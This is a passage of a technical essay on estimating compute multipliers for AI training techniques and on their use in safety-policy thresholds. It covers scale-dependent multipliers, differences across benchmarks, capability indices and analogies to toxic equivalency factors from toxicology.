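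### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic's earlier safety policy used a fourfold rise in effective compute as a trigger for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In the toy case, both models have the same actual training compute, so the whole rise in effective compute comes from the technique. The 5x estimate is above the trigger, but the interval runs from 1.4x to 18x. If the developer has no other evidence and the errors are normal, the chance that the true rise exceeds 4x is a little under two in three.

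With scores this noisy, the developer would need an estimate of at least about 12x to be 95% confident that the rise was more than fourfold, and one below 1.4x to be as confident that it was less than fourfold. With an estimate in between, neither conclusion reaches 95% confidence, so whether new evaluations are required depends on who has the burden of proof. A cautious policy would require them unless the developer can show that the rise was less than fourfold.

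More precise scores could settle whether the trigger applies, but they would require many more questions. If the true multiplier is 5x, each score would need a standard error of about 0.4 points instead of 2. If the choice of questions were the only source of error, that would take more than 13,000 questions instead of 600. Even the ten-run experiment on loss is not quite precise enough, since its interval starts at 3.7x. The decision is easier when much of the rise comes from actual compute, which the developer knows almost exactly. If the new model also used three times as many operations as the old one, the estimated rise would be 15x, with an interval from 4.2x to 54x, and the trigger would clearly apply.

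A developer must also decide how to count a model trained on more text than is compute-optimal, for instance to make it cheaper to run. Suppose such a model uses five times its predecessor's compute but performs only as well as a compute-optimal model trained with 3.5 times the predecessor's compute. The larger run passes a fourfold trigger if effective compute means operations times a multiplier measured on compute-optimal runs, but not if it means the compute a compute-optimal model would need for equal performance.

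Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that researchers had not agreed on which performance measure to use for effective compute, or on when in a model's development to apply it. They considered effective compute suitable for internal decisions at companies, which have the necessary data and tools, such as when to run evaluations. They advised regulators not to use it for now.

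Anthropic had trouble with such predictions too. Its first policy also contained a sixfold scaling buffer as a safety margin for evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not use its techniques to predict the buffer with confidence. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets no fixed multiple of compute as a trigger. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis if the risks from misalignment or automated research significantly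 exceed those already analysed.

The policy still uses effective compute in a footnote about one of its thresholds, a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI systems doing the research. The footnote's example is a normal year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate would fit two years' growth into one, or about 81x. A difference that large is easier to detect than a fourfold rise, but the company must also know the normal rate and judge what caused the change. METR had access to confidential company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

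A limit could also apply to performance directly. Under OpenAI's proposed common limits, as Kaplan describes them, each developer would promise not to cross a given level of loss and other measurements until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Checking a model against such a limit does not require dividing by a slope, so a flat curve would not magnify the error. However, Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and loss does not measure any gain from reinforcement learning.

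## Multipliers that change with the scale of training

The most detailed evidence that a multiplier can change with scale comes from a comparison of LSTMs and Transformers by Gundlach and colleagues, first published in November 2025 and since revised. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, most were worth less than 2x, far too little to account for that total when multiplied together. They therefore tested whether some improvements are worth more at larger scales.

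### LSTMs and Transformers

The experiments used Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, all trained on the same kind of web text with 40 tokens per parameter. For each design, the learning rate was tuned at 11 sizes, and a curve fitted to the results gave a rate for any other size. Training compute was the number of operations in a training step, measured directly, multiplied by the number of steps. A power law was then fitted to the lowest loss each design reached at each amount of compute, from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

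Because the Transformer has the larger scaling exponent, its advantage grows from 7.9x at the looser of two loss thresholds to 29x at the stricter one. The estimated multiplier is about 77x at the training budgets of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared.

These figures rely heavily on the fitted lines. According to the published constants, the Transformer reaches the looser threshold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, below the range of the fit. Comparing individual training curves at that threshold gives 5.9x instead of 7.9x. The LSTM would need roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the stricter threshold. Training the largest LSTM took only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, so the 29x appears to depend on extending the LSTM's line nearly tenfold. The 77x requires an even longer extension.

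Translation results from 2017 give a rough check at larger scales. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) uses the scores that the Transformer's inventors reported. A Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an older design trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 23. A larger Transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly matched a rival trained with 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52. The higher ratio is consistent with a multiplier that grows with compute, but the larger Transformer's rival was an ensemble of several networks, which probably took more compute than one well-designed network would have needed.

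### A pair of methods with nearly parallel curves

In Gundlach and colleagues' nearly parallel pair, the older Transformer lacks four changes made since 2017: to the activation function, the type and position of normalization, the encoding of token positions, and the learning-rate decay schedule. The ratio of the two exponents is about 1.05, inside the 10% margin that keeps a multiplier within a factor of two over a thousandfold increase in compute. The ratio for the Transformer and the LSTM is 1.39, far outside that margin.

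A single multiplier is therefore good enough for this pair over a moderate range, although its value is less certain than the finding that it stays roughly constant. At the same loss, the combined effect of the four changes is 1.33x when estimated from the fitted lines and 2.7x when estimated from the individual training curves. The exponents of Transformers trained with SGD and AdamW also differed little, but the SGD runs were less stable and their curve bent slightly at the start.

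### How much the LSTM result can support

The models are very small by current standards, and much of each one is a table that stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and 384 numbers per token, this table accounts for 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the part that carries information from one token to the next. The table takes up a little under half of the largest Transformer, but is only a minor part of a large language model.

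The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because it had a single layer at every size, while the Transformers got deeper as they got wider. Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse at all the sizes they tested, but their extrapolation depends on one layer remaining best with a million times more compute. They also limited the LSTM's error signals to stretches of 32 tokens, whereas the Transformer could learn directly from connections across all 128 tokens of a sequence. That limit may matter more as models improve and have to learn from more distant words.

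Small tuning errors could change the result considerably because the LSTM's fit covers only about a tenfold range of compute. If its settings were ideal at 10¹⁶ FLOP but left the loss about 0.04 too high at 10¹⁷, the fitted exponent would fall by 0.0065, a quarter of the gap between the two designs' exponents. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, a change of that size lowered the estimate of total progress by 2023 about sevenfold or raised it about elevenfold. When they changed the exponent without holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x, but those changes are inconsistent with the losses they measured.

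The gap in exponents would disappear only if the measured loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP were about 0.17 too high. This error is much larger but not absurd, since dropout alone had raised a small LSTM's loss by 0.6. The experiments make it likely that the multiplier grows with scale, but they are poor evidence for any particular value at 10²² FLOP.

The result also applies only to the older form of LSTM, because Gundlach and colleagues left out later variants. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that one of these, the xLSTM, is "Pareto-dominant" in loss against compute, meaning that no competing model in the comparison reached a lower loss with the same compute. If so, the weak scaling came from the older LSTM's design and isn't shared by every network that reads text one token at a time.

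Another objection, from *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate, is that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. The omissions it lists include the mixture-of-experts designs in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only part of the model for each token. This is a good reason to doubt their account of total progress. It has little bearing on the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers, but it leaves open whether newer techniques also gain with scale.

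### Dividing compute between model size and text

A multiplier can also change with scale when no single pair of exponents describes the difference, as happened when developers changed how they split compute between model size and text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) favoured larger models, recommending about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text for a tenfold increase in compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later recommended increasing both about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Subsequent work attributed the Kaplan result to its use of small models, a parameter count that omitted the vocabulary table, and a training warm-up of the same length for every model.

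Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the switch was worth without training any models. They took DeepMind's formula for the loss as correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a budget C, they inserted the N and D that the Kaplan rule prescribes and calculated the loss. Then they found the smaller budget at which the best split gives the same loss, and divided C by it. The result is

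M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

which has these values:

| Compute under the Kaplan rule (FLOP) | Multiplier from switching to the Chinchilla split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The multiplier first falls and then rises. At the top of the table the Kaplan rule makes models too small, and at the bottom it gives them too little text. Around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules nearly coincide. The two terms in the brackets correspond to these mistakes. The model-size term shrinks quickly as compute grows and the text term shrinks slowly, so their sum does not follow a power law.

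A team that compared the rules between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP would have found a gain of at most 1.2x and nearly parallel curves. Those runs would not have shown that the Kaplan rule wastes more than nine tenths of the compute at 10²⁴ FLOP. In this case, a formula that treats model size and the amount of training text separately predicts the growth in the gain, which a straight line through the small runs misses.

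Developers may never have followed the Kaplan rule so closely. At GPT-3's compute budget, the rule gives about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and the formula gives a multiplier of 11x. OpenAI chose a less extreme split, which used only about three times the necessary compute. Gundlach and colleagues also note that the training recipes for many models of the period are unknown.

### Techniques that help only at larger scales

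Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, proposed sorting techniques into two groups. Compute-independent techniques give similar gains at small and large scales. Compute-dependent techniques help little, or even do harm, at small scales but help a great deal at large ones. They tested several techniques on small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps, and the multiplier compares the number of steps needed to reach the same loss with and without the technique.

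| Technique | What it does | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored information between parts of the attention mechanism, to save memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Looks at only some of the earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the relative positions of tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
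| FlashAttention | Moves data through the chip more efficiently | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Sanderson and colleagues classified the first two techniques as compute-dependent and the other three as compute-independent. However, the multipliers for layer normalization and rotary encoding both fell between the two sizes, and the combined multiplier for these two techniques and FlashAttention fell from 3.5x to 1.8x. "Compute-independent" here means that a technique helped at both sizes, which is a much weaker condition than having parallel curves.

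The experiment is also too noisy, and covers too narrow a range of compute, to establish trends. FlashAttention performs the same calculation in a different order, so its true multiplier in FLOP is 1, which makes it a check on the method. At the larger size, its loss differed from the baseline by 0.010. Multi-query attention differed by only 0.007, so its multiplier of 0.93 is indistinguishable from no effect. The two sizes differ in compute by a factor of only about 2.2.

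The multiplier of 0.96 that Sanderson and colleagues report for sparse attention at the larger size looks wrong. Sparse attention's lowest loss was 3.418, compared with the baseline's 3.542, so it must have reached the baseline's final loss within the allotted steps. By their definition, its multiplier should be at least 1.

The case for calling multi-query attention compute-dependent rests partly on its savings in run-time compute, which a training-compute multiplier should not include. The inventor of multi-query attention reported that it made generating text about 12 times faster but left training time almost unchanged.

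Josephson (2025), a member of the team, presented the results in a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* The post argued that the largest advances in AI have needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm. If so, developers who test only on small models will miss some of the best ideas. Tom Davidson, first author of the 2023 paper on compute-equivalent gains, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that a leading company's "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

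The LSTM comparison supports Davidson, since the difference in slope was visible in models of under 30 million parameters. The Kaplan rule is a counterexample, because small runs did not reveal the problem. Epoch AI sees dependence on scale as a possible bottleneck for AI systems that automate AI research, since they might need ever larger training runs to keep making progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that dependence on scale could make very rapid automated progress more or less likely, depending on one's other assumptions.

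### Replacing the single number with a function

Toxicologists often compare chemicals whose dose-response curves are not parallel. In 1964 the statistician Jerome Cornfield showed how to describe such pairs with a potency function. Suppose each method's performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with intercept a₀ and slope b₀ for the reference and a₁ and b₁ for the new method. To find the multiplier at performance P, one calculates the compute each method needs to reach P and subtracts the logarithms:

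log(C₀/C₁) = (P − a₀)/b₀ − (P − a₁)/b₁

If the slopes are equal, P cancels and a constant remains. In the version of the toy case where the new method gains 14 points for every tenfold increase in compute and the reference gains 10, the formula becomes

log(C₀/C₁) = 0.0286·P − 1.214

The multiplier is 5x at a score of 67%, and it nearly doubles with every further ten points. Below a score of 42.5%, the multiplier is less than 1, which means the new method needs more compute than the old one to reach the same score.

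Ritz, Cedergreen and colleagues (2006), in *Relative potency in nonsimilar dose–response curves*, extended the method to S-shaped curves with different plateaus. They work with herbicides. A farmer wants to know the dose that achieves 90% of the effect on weeds and the dose at which the crop begins to suffer, for which researchers use the 10% level. A ratio measured at the half-maximal dose can be badly wrong for both. Ritz and colleagues find the dose on each curve that produces the response the user cares about, then divide one dose by the other.

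Five years later, Dinse and Umbach's *Characterizing non-constant relative potency* (2011) defined relative potency as a function of the response, the dose of either chemical, or the fraction of the way from a curve's lower limit to its upper one. These versions all contain the same information if both curves have the same limits. If the limits differ, the last version compares unequal responses, and whether that is acceptable depends on why the limits differ.

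Suppose two teams run the same benchmark, but a fault in one team's scoring software rejects 5% of correct answers, so its models can score at most 95%. This limit has nothing to do with the training method, so it is reasonable to compare models at the same fraction of each team's maximum score. But if a method levels off at 95% because its models cannot read long documents, the limit is a real weakness, and the comparison should use the unadjusted scores.

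### Which method has the stated compute

A multiplier "at 10²² FLOP" is ambiguous when the two methods' curves are not parallel. Suppose the methods have the same irreducible loss, their curves cross at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the exponents are 0.08 for the reference and 0.10 for the new method. Starting from the crossing, each time the new method's compute grows 10-fold, the reference's compute must grow about 18-fold (10^1.25) to reach the same loss.

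If the new method has 10²² FLOP, it is 6 steps above the crossing. The reference then needs 7.5 steps to match it, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the multiplier is 32x. If the reference has 10²² FLOP, the new method needs only 4.8 steps, or 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the multiplier is 16x. The difference between the two readings widens with scale:

| Stated compute (FLOP) | Multiplier if the new method has it | Multiplier if the reference has it |
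|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁰ | 10 | 6.3 |
| 10²² | 32 | 16 |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 40 |
| 10²⁶ | 316 | 100 |

Davidson and colleagues' definition holds the new method's compute fixed. It suits a forecaster who wants the effective compute of a planned training run, because the forecaster multiplies the run's budget. Gundlach and colleagues' definition holds the reference's compute fixed, and it suits someone who asks how little compute a new method would need to reproduce an existing model. A forecaster who multiplied a planned budget of 10²² FLOP by the 16x from this second definition would understate effective compute by half.

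The difference is larger for LSTMs and Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a gain of 352x from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers that follow the Kaplan rule, and a further 3.7x from adopting the Chinchilla split, or about 1,300x in total. Their published constants give roughly 1,400x if the Transformer has the 2023 budget, and 230x if the LSTM has it. They therefore seem to have fixed the new method's compute when calculating the 1,300x, contrary to their formal definition.

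### Reporting a multiplier that varies

*Data-Driven Method to Estimate Nonlinear Chemical Equivalence* treats unequal slopes as the more likely case in toxicology and concludes that any single conversion factor must refer to a specific concentration. A compute multiplier must likewise refer to a specific amount of compute. A usable claim for the toy case would be "2x at 10²³ FLOP, 5x at 10²⁴ and 12x at 10²⁵, measured by the new method's compute", along with the range of compute used in the actual training runs. If those runs stopped at 10²⁴, the 12x figure should be labeled an extrapolation.

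When a table would be too detailed, the multiplier can be given as a range. *Identification of Thyroid Receptor Ant/Agonists in Water Sources* expressed the effect of water samples on a hormone receptor as an equivalent amount of a standard chemical. Most of the curves were not parallel, so the paper reported the equivalent as a range. In the toy case, the range would be 2x to 12x for scores between 53% and 81%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range would not narrow with more training runs.

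An extrapolated function also depends on whether the fit includes the irreducible loss. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving it out makes the exponents far too small, and a loss curve should bend on a log-log plot. For the published LSTM and Transformer curves, fits without an irreducible loss between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP would give exponents of 0.042 and 0.053 instead of 0.067 and 0.093. If the Transformer's compute then increased another 100,000-fold, the multiplier would grow about 23-fold instead of 87-fold.

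*LayerRoPE* (2026), which tests a modified Transformer, is a good example of stating a single figure with its conditions. The fitted loss curves have a different exponent for each method but the same irreducible loss. The reported saving of 3.4x is the compute used to train a standard model with 1 billion parameters, divided by the compute at which the new method's curve reaches the same loss. That loss lies between those of two models the researchers trained with the new method, so they did not have to extrapolate. They note that all their models had the same ratio of text to parameters, so the curves do not show the best loss each method could reach with a given amount of compute. The 3.4x does not depend on their runs with 6.7 billion parameters, a size at which they could not tune the learning rate.

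## Multipliers that differ between benchmarks and kinds of task

A technique can have very different multipliers on different benchmarks, even at a fixed training scale. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated multipliers for instruction tuning, which trains a finished model on examples of people following instructions and then rewards it for answers that human judges prefer. Their estimates were above 3,900x for following instructions and above 130x on three other language tests, with no gain on many more. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical papers was estimated at about 5x on science benchmarks and more than 67x on mathematics. If these benchmarks shared one index, each technique would have the same multiplier on all of them at a given amount of compute.

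### How much of the spread comes from the method

The table shows the highest and lowest estimates for four techniques. For instruction tuning, it leaves out the 3,900x estimate, which comes from a different calculation.

| Technique | High estimate | Models compared for it (parameters) | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | >130x (truthfulness, summaries) | 1.3 billion and 175 billion | No gain (many language tests) |
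| Cleaned technical data | >67x (MATH, OCWCourses) | 8 billion and 540 billion | About 5x (GSM8k, MMLU-STEM) |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | >43x (Wikitext103) | 172 million and 7.5 billion | Almost no gain (LAMBADA) |
| Solved examples in the prompt | >26x (SuperGLUE) | 6.7 billion and 175 billion | About 2x (PhysicalQA) |

In every row, the small improved model beat the largest reference model available, so the bound is the ratio between the two. If OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model had been 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, the same result would have given a bound of "more than 10x". The bounds therefore can't show which technique helps most.

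The 3,900x is the product of two bounds, 30x for training on examples and 130x for training on human preferences. Multiplying them assumes that the curves stay parallel far beyond the data, since the largest model compared had only about 130 times the compute of the smallest. Davidson and colleagues also call this measure overly optimistic, because the training rewarded exactly what the judges preferred.

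For the cleaned data, the estimates divide hard tests from easier ones, rather than science from mathematics. GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, has a multiplier of about 5x, while OCWCourses, a set of university science problems, is in the high group. Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute and got 1,700x for MATH and 5x for GSM8k. With majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer, the MATH figure rose to 1.2 million. They considered some of these values implausibly high. If the reference curve were nearly flat on the hard tests, modest gains would produce such values.

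A lower bound can conflict with a low estimate, though not with another lower bound. On the two easier benchmarks, a 62-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data scored slightly below the 540-billion-parameter reference model, so the gain there is below 9x. This conflicts with the lower bound of 67x. However, that bound comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, and a strict test of the shared index requires using the same model on both benchmarks.

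The text-lookup technique allows that stricter test. With it, a model of 172 million parameters beat a reference model 43 times larger on Wikitext103 and one 8 times larger on C4, a collection of web pages. The model hardly improved on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. Wikitext103 consists of Wikipedia articles, and a large store of text probably contains close matches for them. The lower-bound method makes the size of these differences unreliable, but that can't be why the same small model gains so much on one test and almost nothing on another.

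### Knowledge and code

Controlled experiments also show that skills respond differently to training. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss on correct answers. They used 19 datasets, each testing either factual knowledge or code, and checked whether their initial observations on one group of datasets held on another.

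The best models for knowledge were larger and were trained on less text than the best models for code. The mix of training text could have caused this, since it was about 58% factual documents and 20% code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the mix at the smallest budget, with code ranging from 11% to more than 80% and factual documents from 22% to 85%. A larger share of relevant text raised the best model size for either skill, but when the shares were equal, the best model for knowledge was still larger. The researchers suggest this is because facts are harder to compress than code.

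A developer who moves from oversized models to smaller ones trained on more text should therefore gain more on code than on knowledge, though the difference is probably modest. At the smallest compute budget, the best model size for one skill varied by almost 50% with the mix of training text and by more than 30% with the choice of validation text. At the three largest budgets, the choice of validation text still changed the best size by more than 10%. According to DeepMind's loss formula, a model 50% larger than the best size needs only about 5% more compute to reach the same loss, and a model half the best size needs about 16% more. Such errors in model size can't turn a multiplier of 5x into one of 67x.

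The content of the training text has a larger effect. Adding code lowered the loss on code by more than moving to the next compute budget, which was about 2.2x larger on average. The total amount of text was fixed for a given model, so adding code meant removing other text. The same change could therefore have a multiplier well above 1 on code and below 1 on knowledge.

### Benchmarks without a smooth curve

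On some benchmarks the reference method's score does not rise steadily with compute, so there may be no single amount of compute at which it matches the new method's score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

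The study that classed 39% of tasks as predictable plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of compute, and counted a task only if a simple transformation made the trend close to a straight line. A multiplier requires only that the score keep rising, even if it jumps suddenly, so the share of tasks with a usable reference curve may be higher than 39%. On a task where scores rise and then fall, however, two amounts of compute can give the same score, and on a task without a trend the multiplier is meaningless.

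The shape of a task's trend can also depend on the experiment. Two research groups tested ten of the same tasks, and Lourie and colleagues show that their results differed clearly on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's results but improved steadily in the other's, which used a different number of answer choices. One group found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Testing a wider range of models could fix the BoolQ problem, but fixing the CommonsenseQA problem would require testing both methods on the same version of the test.

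Pretraining loss isn't a reliable shared index either when the training text differs. The same study compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. Both groups followed the same curve relating loss on C4 to performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. But when loss was measured on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared to do much better on HellaSwag at equal loss. Switching from C4 loss to code loss also reversed which group looked better on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation.

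Loss may be a much better guide to capability when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and co-workers that such models have equal capabilities if their pretraining loss is equal, even if they differ in size, settings, architecture or tokenizer. If this holds generally, a better architecture or optimizer can have one multiplier for all benchmarks, at least until post-training changes the models. The finding doesn't cover better training data, whose multiplier may differ between benchmarks. Patel and Han's 3.7x for better models should therefore be more likely to hold on other benchmarks than their 12.0x for better data.

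### How a capability index works

Forecasters who don't want to depend on one benchmark often use a capability index. A widely used one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has one capability, θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(θ − d)))

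A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On two imaginary benchmarks, both with a slope of 2, the formula gives these scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (d = 1) | 82% | 96% | 14 points |
| Harder (d = 2) | 39% | 79% | 40 points |

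In practice, Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They fitted all three together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, the researchers set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's public index uses a different scale.

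This procedure assumes that capability has a single dimension. Suppose half the benchmarks test coding and half test history, all equally difficult. One model scores 80% on coding and 40% on history, and another scores the reverse. The best fit gives both models the same capability and predicts a score of 60% on every benchmark. The index looks normal, and only the 20-point prediction errors show that one number does not describe these models. Ho and colleagues write that real capabilities "of course" cannot be reduced to one number, and say they chose the assumption for its simplicity.

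### Is one dimension good enough?

Benchmark scores tend to rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) cites earlier work that found strong correlations between question-answering benchmarks. In the data Ho and colleagues used, the single index accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, more than most individual benchmarks did. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

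Much of this agreement arises because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, so it doesn't show that a particular technique improves everything in the same proportion. Similarly, height and weight are correlated across people, but a diet changes only weight.

Even a good overall fit can include errors large enough to change a multiplier substantially. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, the index rose by about 0.39 on average for each tenfold increase in compute. Near a score of 50% on the harder imaginary benchmark, an error of ten percentage points corresponds to 0.2 on the index, which at that rate is equivalent to about 3.3x compute.

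Some of the index's errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of essentially the same data in which two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability, and the second combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

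An index can also hide narrow gains. Suppose a technique has a multiplier of 100x on four coding benchmarks and 1x on the other 34. If every benchmark has the same weight and the same reference slope, the average on a logarithmic scale is only 1.6x. The result also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting each coding benchmark into two halves would raise the average to 2.4x with the same models and questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrary split like this doubles a benchmark's weight.

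The benchmarks are also not a random sample of useful tasks. Developers and researchers lose interest in a test once every model passes it, and they design new ones on which current models differ. If the leading companies concentrate on coding, new coding tests are likely to follow, and techniques that help with coding will then count for more. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. An index is useful for ranking models across many years of tests, but its multiplier describes a particular mixture of tasks.

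### One factor for every toxic effect

Toxicologists have used a single conversion factor for many different effects since the 1980s. Dioxins and similar compounds usually occur as mixtures in food. Regulators express each one as an equivalent amount of TCDD, the best-known dioxin, by multiplying its quantity by a toxic equivalency factor. Ten units of TCDD and 100 units of a compound with a factor of 0.1 therefore count as 20 units of TCDD. Effective compute is likewise an amount of training compute multiplied by a conversion factor.

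Measured potency varies with the effect. *The 2005 World Health Organization Reevaluation of Human and Mammalian Toxic Equivalency Factors* (Van den Berg, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2006) reports that one furan was 0.2 to 0.3 times as potent as TCDD for tumours in rats and 0.7 to 1.1 times as potent for other effects. The expert panel gave it a single factor of 0.3. Many rat studies supported another compound's factor of 0.1, but results from some human cells suggested values one or two orders of magnitude lower. The panel noted that dose-response curves should ideally be parallel but often aren't.

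The panel assigned factors in steps of half an order of magnitude and assumed an error of at least that much in either direction, so a factor of 0.1 means roughly 0.03 to 0.3. The US National Academies likewise described the factors as "order-of-magnitude" values.

Regulators accept such rough figures partly because the compounds all work by binding to the same receptor, which the panel requires of any compound it admits. People also take in dozens of them at once, so regulators need a total. In several animal studies of mixtures, the factors predicted the combined effect to within about a factor of two, an accuracy the panel found somewhat surprising. The panel also tended to choose values towards the high end of the measurements, so that errors would more often overstate the danger than understate it.

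A single factor can be badly wrong when there is no common mechanism. Fey, Goodrum and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mixtures' Additivity Supported by Empirical Data?*, exposed zebrafish embryos to two chemicals from firefighting foam. One was at least 20,000 times as potent as the other in its effect on the swim bladder. For body length, the ratio was at least 300 based on the highest doses without a significant effect, but 7.5 based on the lowest doses with one. The whole difference arises because those two doses were about 40-fold apart for the stronger chemical. These ratios depend on the doses tested, much as Davidson and colleagues' bounds depend on the sizes of the available models. The mixture's effects did not support simple addition either.

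Most AI techniques have no counterpart to the dioxin receptor, although pretraining loss may come close when the training data stay the same. For the cleaned technical data, no single factor lies within half an order of magnitude of both 5x and 67x, so even the panel's generous tolerance would not cover them. A safety regulator could copy the panel's preference for high values, but doing so would bias a forecaster's estimate.

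Toxicologists have since replaced much of the panel's judgement with a statistical procedure. *A multi-tiered hierarchical Bayesian approach to derive toxic equivalency factors (TEFs)* (Ring, 2024) describes a database that grew from 634 potency estimates in 2004 to 1,269 in 2021, with full dose-response data for 570 of them. The method fits curves within each study, then estimates an average curve for each compound. It allows lower-quality studies to lie further from that average and gives an uncertainty range for every factor. In 2022 a World Health Organization panel adopted the results for all but one group of compounds. The European Food Safety Authority has used the new factors in its latest risk assessment, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Europeans' Exposure to Dioxins, DL-PCBs in Food Still Too High* (2026).

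### Testing whether the multipliers agree

An AI team can use a simpler version of this approach. Before training, it chooses several benchmarks for each kind of task and a margin for how far their multipliers may differ. It then runs the same models on every benchmark and estimates a separate multiplier for each, using the same compute for the new method each time. The team can't estimate a multiplier from a benchmark on which the reference score does not clearly rise, and it should list any such benchmarks.

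Suppose a team gets these invented results, each with a standard error of 0.10 on the base-10 logarithm of the multiplier:

| Kind of task | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Third benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6x | 8x | 10x |
| Knowledge | 1.5x | 2x | 2.5x |

Let μₖ be the log multiplier on benchmark k, sₖ its standard error, and μ̄ the average of the log multipliers, weighted by 1/sₖ². A standard test for disagreement uses

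Q = Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² / sₖ²

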